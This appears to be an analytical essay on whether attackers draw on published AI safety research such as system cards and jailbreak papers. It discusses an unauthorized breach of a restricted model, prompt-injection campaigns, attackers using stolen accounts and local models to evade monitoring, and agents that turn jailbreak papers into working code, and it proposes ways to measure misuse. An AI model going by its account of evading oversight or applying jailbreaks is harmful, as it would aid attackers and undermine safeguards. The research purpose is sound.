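A small group of unauthorised users from a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos on the same day. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had a login, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. The group guessed the model's online location using information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI company, according to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026). Its members showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. Anthropic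 said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

The users' interest in Mythos Preview may have had little to do with its ability to break into computers. The channel's members look for information about unreleased models of all kinds, and the group reportedly had access to several others from Anthropic. They used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. This may not prove that their intentions were harmless, since ETV Bharat reports that they avoided cybersecurity tasks to reduce the risk of detection.

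Nothing in the reports suggests that they used the system card, for example by picking a task on which it described weak safeguards or by repeating one of its tests. To get in, they needed a login and an internet address, which a system card doesn't contain. They could have learned all they needed to know about the model's abilities from news headlines.

The Russian-speaking criminal group that used prompt injection against AI companies also tried to get an unreleased Claude model. This shows that serious criminals want stronger models. They would want them even if developers published no test results, because they can learn that a model is powerful from rumours, demonstrations and other users' experience.

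In the misuse cases Anthropic selected from December 2025 to August 2026, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was an illicit attempt at distillation. If attackers chose models by their test scores, the most capable ones should appear often in such cases.

Attackers may have ignored the test results, or read them and been unable to act on them. They couldn't easily get a Mythos-class model for much of this period, and Anthropic says its safeguards greatly reduce how much these models help with hacking. Anthropic has an interest in making that claim, but restricted access alone could explain most of the pattern.

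The forums also provide a little evidence. Hughes and colleagues followed them for three months after the announcement and described growing use of Claude for programming. That growth had begun in January, so publicity about Mythos Preview can't have started it.

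## What can this evidence not see?

Nobody has found an attacker who used a system card. That could mean attackers don't use them, or that nobody was in a position to notice. The same doubt applies to most of the negative findings about attack papers. Some gaps in the evidence make research use look rarer than it is, and others make it look more common.

### Blind spots at AI companies

AI companies can't see what users read before typing a prompt, so their reports understate how much malicious actors use research. This is especially true for skilled readers, who have the least need to copy a published prompt word for word.

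Investigators may learn little even from an attacker's finished program. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a script that criminals planned to use to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. The group's investigators were highly confident that an AI model had helped, because the code was full of explanatory comments and included an invented severity score. They didn't think the model was Gemini, so they had no conversation to examine. Investigators who have to infer from a program's style that its author used AI have little hope of finding out what the author had been reading.

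Many attackers also hide who they are. According to the same report, they cycle through trial accounts and reach models through middlemen who keep them anonymous. Others steal access. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that used leaked credentials to send millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours. It also describes underground shops that resell stolen access. A company that examines a stolen account may find several strangers' requests under the name of an innocent business.

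People who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no record with any AI company. Dupont and colleagues found that forum members valued local models partly as a way to avoid monitoring. The operator of exploit_agent, the system that turns security updates into attacks, used both commercial and local models, and Google's evidence came from a server the operator had left exposed. Some attackers' computers do hold logs of their prompts. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) found mostly simple claims of permission in such logs, but the logs come from attackers who made mistakes.

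A company may also know more than it publishes, which would make research look less used than it is. If its investigators recognised a method from an attack paper, naming the paper would tell other attackers what works, and would embarrass the company if it had published the paper itself. So when a threat-intelligence report gives no source for a method, the investigators may have found none, not looked, or decided not to say. Outsiders can't check which, because, as Hughes and colleagues point out, companies generally don't release the data behind these reports.

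The companies prefer to publish notable cases, so a reader who counted methods from research in those cases could instead overestimate how often ordinary attackers use them.

### Quiet forum members and private groups

Forums mainly show us people who like to talk in public. Members with a method that works have reason to keep it to themselves, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the most effective users of AI may not post their results.

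Discussion of a method can fade because the method works. Forum members talked a lot about using AI to write articles for spam websites soon after ChatGPT came out, and then steadily less. Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the method had started to work well, leaving less to discuss. The same could happen with a jailbreak from a paper, and anyone counting posts would mistake the decline for a loss of interest.

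Hughes and colleagues have a good reply to the general worry that members may not discuss what they find. If members had found something very useful, somebody would normally start selling tools or services based on it, and the advertisements would be visible. This is persuasive for methods that many customers can use at once, but less so for a jailbreak that stops working when the developer notices it, since the owner may earn more by keeping it secret. Hughes and colleagues also accept that some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube.

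Open forums contain many beginners, who are less likely than experienced criminals to read research, and the search tool that Dupont and colleagues used may have missed relevant posts written in slang. Both problems make criminals' overall use of research look lower than it is. But forum posts can also make it look higher, because a member who shares a link to a paper may never try the method.

State hackers and professional gangs mostly discuss their work in private, so outsiders see those discussions only when they leak. Craig Costello, a computer scientist quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, thinks state-backed groups still have an edge in long, sophisticated operations. Investigators are likely to miss some of these operations. The missing cases probably include many people who read research closely, but also many who could have invented the same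 methods without it. Finding them might greatly raise the number of attackers known to have read a paper but add few who needed to.

### Reasons to expect exaggeration

Security companies profit when customers are worried, so their reports may overstate how much attackers do with AI. In May 2026, Google's John Hultquist said that attackers had probably used AI to find many more unknown software flaws than investigators had linked to it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He is probably right, since investigators can't expect to trace every case. But Google sells security services, and we can't estimate from his statement how many cases investigators miss.

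Dupont and colleagues cite an example of exaggeration by academics, a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management that claimed 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled. Experienced security professionals quickly debunked it. Even an accurate figure would only measure how widely attackers use AI, and would provide little evidence about whether they learned their methods from published research.

The use of public tools is much easier to detect than the use of papers. According to Help Net Security, AI hacking tools tend to leave recognisable traffic and code because they work quickly rather than stealthily. On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned organisations about one of these tools, ARTEX, by name. Reading a paper leaves no similar trace. Attackers seem to prefer tools to papers, but part of this apparent preference may be because tools leave more evidence.

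### Using research without reading it

An attacker can use a published method without seeing the publication. For example, someone might explain a paper in a video, a viewer might post a summary on a forum, and another forum member might turn that post into a script. By then, the paper's title and original wording may be gone. If police seized the computer of a person who ran the script, they would not find the paper, and the person could truthfully deny having read it.

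The add-on made from old WooYun bug reports is a real example of such an intermediary. An attacker who installs it draws on the reports without having to open them. The add-on's name reveals its source, but a chatbot has no such label. Developers train chatbots on huge amounts of internet text, which probably includes many attack papers and discussions of them. If a chatbot suggests a way past a filter, neither the user nor the developer may be able to tell which document the suggestion came from, or whether it came from any single document.

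Indirect use makes research look less influential than it is, but also obscures how much any publication contributed. An attacker may have learned a method through a paper's readers, through hobbyists who discovered it independently, or both. Without the paper, the attacker might have learned it a month later or never.

AI agents could make indirect use much more common. An agent that can search the web and write code could find a publication and reproduce its method for a user who doesn't know the publication exists. The user would only have to give the agent a goal, as long as the agent doesn't refuse the request.

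There is good evidence from 2026 that attackers use AI in this way with published information about software flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November that exploit_agent could go from a published update to an attack without a person directing each step. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst there, told Information Age that this was the first time the group had identified an attacker automating the whole process, from finding a flaw to breaking in. In an August campaign, attackers used language models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets, then attacked hundreds of organisations through PaperCut, a printer management program.

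The evidence about attacks on AI models comes from laboratories. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents, built to test models' defences, that turned 30 jailbreak papers into working code in an average of 28 minutes each. For eight of those papers, the system had only the text. Withholding a paper's code may therefore offer less protection than it used to. But the study involved no malicious users, and no malicious user is publicly known to have had an agent find and apply a jailbreak paper.

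Agents also fail. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), agents tested on 80 published software flaws did well with simple flaws in code libraries but consistently failed when an attack required several connected components and a login. Models have improved since then, and exploit_agent shows that some attackers now trust them with real targets. But hundreds of supposed proofs of concept that didn't work appeared online after updates for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, came out on 21 October 2026.

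AI agents might make some uses of research easier to detect. An AI company can't see whether a user read a paper before opening its chatbot, but if the company's agent fetches the paper for the user, the paper's URL may appear in the company's records. Attackers who run agents on local models would still leave no such record.

### How much could 200 negative cases show?

A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows how much missed cases matter. Suppose investigators examine 200 attacks and find no sign that any of the attackers used published AI safety research.

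Let *p* be the share of all attacks in which the attacker used such research, and *d* the chance that investigators would detect it if so. The chance that one case shows detectable use is *p* × *d*. The chance that 200 cases show none is therefore

(1 − *pd*)^200.

To find the 95% upper bound, we look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true share were any higher, investigators would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *pd*)^200 = 0.05 gives

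*pd* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015.

If investigators detect every use, *d* is 1 and the upper bound on *p* is about 1.5%. If they detect only one use in five, *d* is 0.2 and the bound is 0.015 ÷ 0.2, or about 7.5%. If they detect one in fifty, the bound is about 75%, and we have learned almost nothing from the 200 cases.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 200 attacks came from 20 gangs, each of which used the same methods every time, there would be only 20 independent observations, and the bound would rise from 1.5% to about 14%, even with perfect detection.

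The result also depends on the cases being representative. If all 200 attackers were careless enough to get caught, it would apply only to careless attackers. A sample of 2,000 such attackers would be no more informative about careful ones. The people most likely to use research, such as those who have studied how companies catch misuse, might also be the least likely to get caught.

Even a good sample would probably miss the rare attackers who might cause a catastrophe. Suppose one attacker in 10,000 is willing and able to kill large numbers of people. A random sample of 200 attackers would include none of them about 98% of the time. Even if all of these rare attackers read evaluation reports, the sample would almost always look the same as if none did. The upper bound on how often attackers use research therefore doesn't limit how much harm they do with it, because a tiny fraction of attacks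 could account for most of the harm.

No one knows how often investigators recognize that an attack drew on a published paper, but AI companies could estimate it. A company could have staff carry out harmless mock attacks, some based on published papers and some not, and mix the records into its investigators' ordinary work. If the investigators identified the paper in four of twenty paper-based attacks, that would suggest a detection rate of about 20%. The mock attackers would have to hide as well as real ones do, or the estimate would be too high.

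### When researchers withhold the dangerous details

Researchers and developers have withheld some of the material most likely to help an attacker. Urbina and colleagues never published their list of toxic molecules, and Maple and colleagues did not release their jailbreak prompts. The record therefore mostly shows what happens when people publish the less dangerous part of what they know.

A lack of misuse of published attacks doesn't show whether withholding other attacks prevented harm. Suppose researchers discover 100 attacks, publish 90 and withhold the ten worst, and nobody misuses the 90. Criminals might have used the other ten if they had been published, in which case withholding them worked. They might have ignored those too, so withholding them was unnecessary. Or they might have discovered the ten themselves and be using them undetected, in which case the danger was real but withholding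 them didn't prevent it. We would see the same lack of misuse in all three cases.

For this reason, a good record under present publishing habits would not show that it is safe to publish everything. Nor would it show that secrecy does more good than harm, since defenders might have used the missing details to fix their systems. Comparing attacks that researchers published in full with attacks they held back would be misleading, because they held back the ones that seemed more dangerous.

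Accidents are more informative, because they release material that somebody meant to keep private. The Cline attacker seems to have copied tests that Adnan Khan had left visible online, so keeping them private would probably have made a difference. But the case involved a working attack on a specific product, so it is weak evidence about the effects of publishing more general findings.

Withheld code and prompts also can't explain the lack of known misuse in every case. Half of the papers on AI hacking agents that Happe and Cito audited came with public code or offensive prompts, so if attackers rarely use that material, it isn't because it was kept secret.

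### Studies that would reveal more

The best way to find out whether attackers take methods from papers would be to track a few techniques over time. Before a paper comes out, researchers would choose a distinctive technique from it and agree on what would count as a match. AI companies would then search their records from before publication to see whether people were already using the technique, and from after publication to see how quickly it spread and whether it reached accounts involved in crime. Researchers could strengthen the study by randomly choosing which finished papers to release immediately and which to delay by six months.

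Many of the first matches would come from students and other researchers trying the technique out, so companies would have to separate them from attackers. The companies would still miss people who use local models or put the idea into their own words. The study would also involve searching the private conversations of millions of people. A company could reduce the intrusion by running the search itself and publishing only totals, but outsiders would then have to trust its counts. If release dates were randomized, researchers would be delaying a warning that some defenders need, or releasing an attack early partly to see who uses it.

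Researchers could also put identifiable markers in published material, such as an invented name or an odd but harmless phrase in a sample prompt. The paper, the code and the copies sent to trusted experts would each carry a different marker. If one later appeared in an attack, investigators would know which version the attacker's text came from. The made-up program name in Khan's tests accidentally served as such a marker.

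Markers placed in published text can reveal copied text but not borrowed ideas. Attackers can remove them, and a chatbot asked to rewrite a prompt may remove them accidentally. Finding no marker would therefore be much weaker evidence against copying than finding one would be for it. A passive marker raises few ethical problems, but using one that secretly reports back whenever somebody opens the file would mean spying on every reader, most of them honest. Researchers also shouldn't release an attack that still works just to see where it turns up. They could use one that developers have already blocked, though criminals would have less reason to copy it.

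Police search seized devices mainly for evidence of the crime, and may ignore a research paper that doesn't help to prove it. Examiners could instead systematically record whether each device contained an attack paper, evaluation report, system card or list of jailbreaks, when the owner opened it, and whether that was before the attack. Two people should code each device independently. The study would also need a comparison group, such as hobbyists who volunteered their reading histories, because many people interested in AI download papers and commit no crime.

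Data from seized devices would give the best view of what attackers read, but only for attackers whom the police catch and whose devices they can unlock. Few state hackers would ever appear in the data. Finding a paper on a device also doesn't prove that the device's owner used it.

Using seized devices for research raises serious ethical problems. Hughes and colleagues studied forum members without asking their consent, which ethical guidelines allow for publicly accessible communities, and protected them by altering quotations and not naming forums. But people whose devices the police seize have not chosen to make the contents public, and the devices may also contain private information about victims, relatives and people who have not been convicted of a crime. Researchers should work only with closed cases and receive coded answers instead of files. Courts and police would also have to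 avoid treating an interest in AI safety research as a sign of guilt.

A cheaper improvement would be to add a standard field for the source of the attacker's method to incident reports. Investigators would choose from a short list:

- copied text or code;
- a named public tool;
- the attacker's own statement;
- a resemblance to published work;
- no source found after a search;
- no search made.

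The last two options matter most when an incident report doesn't mention a source, because the omission could currently mean either. Investigators should also record the earliest known use of the method, so readers can tell whether the publication came first.

The field would be only as accurate as the investigation behind it. A hurried analyst might name the first similar paper a search turned up, and a security company might name its own research for publicity. A wrong answer could damage the reputation of an uninvolved researcher, so anyone named should have a chance to reply before publication. Even a correct answer could advertise the method to other attackers. Companies could avoid both problems by sending the details to a confidential register that publishes only yearly totals, but outsiders could not then check individual cases.
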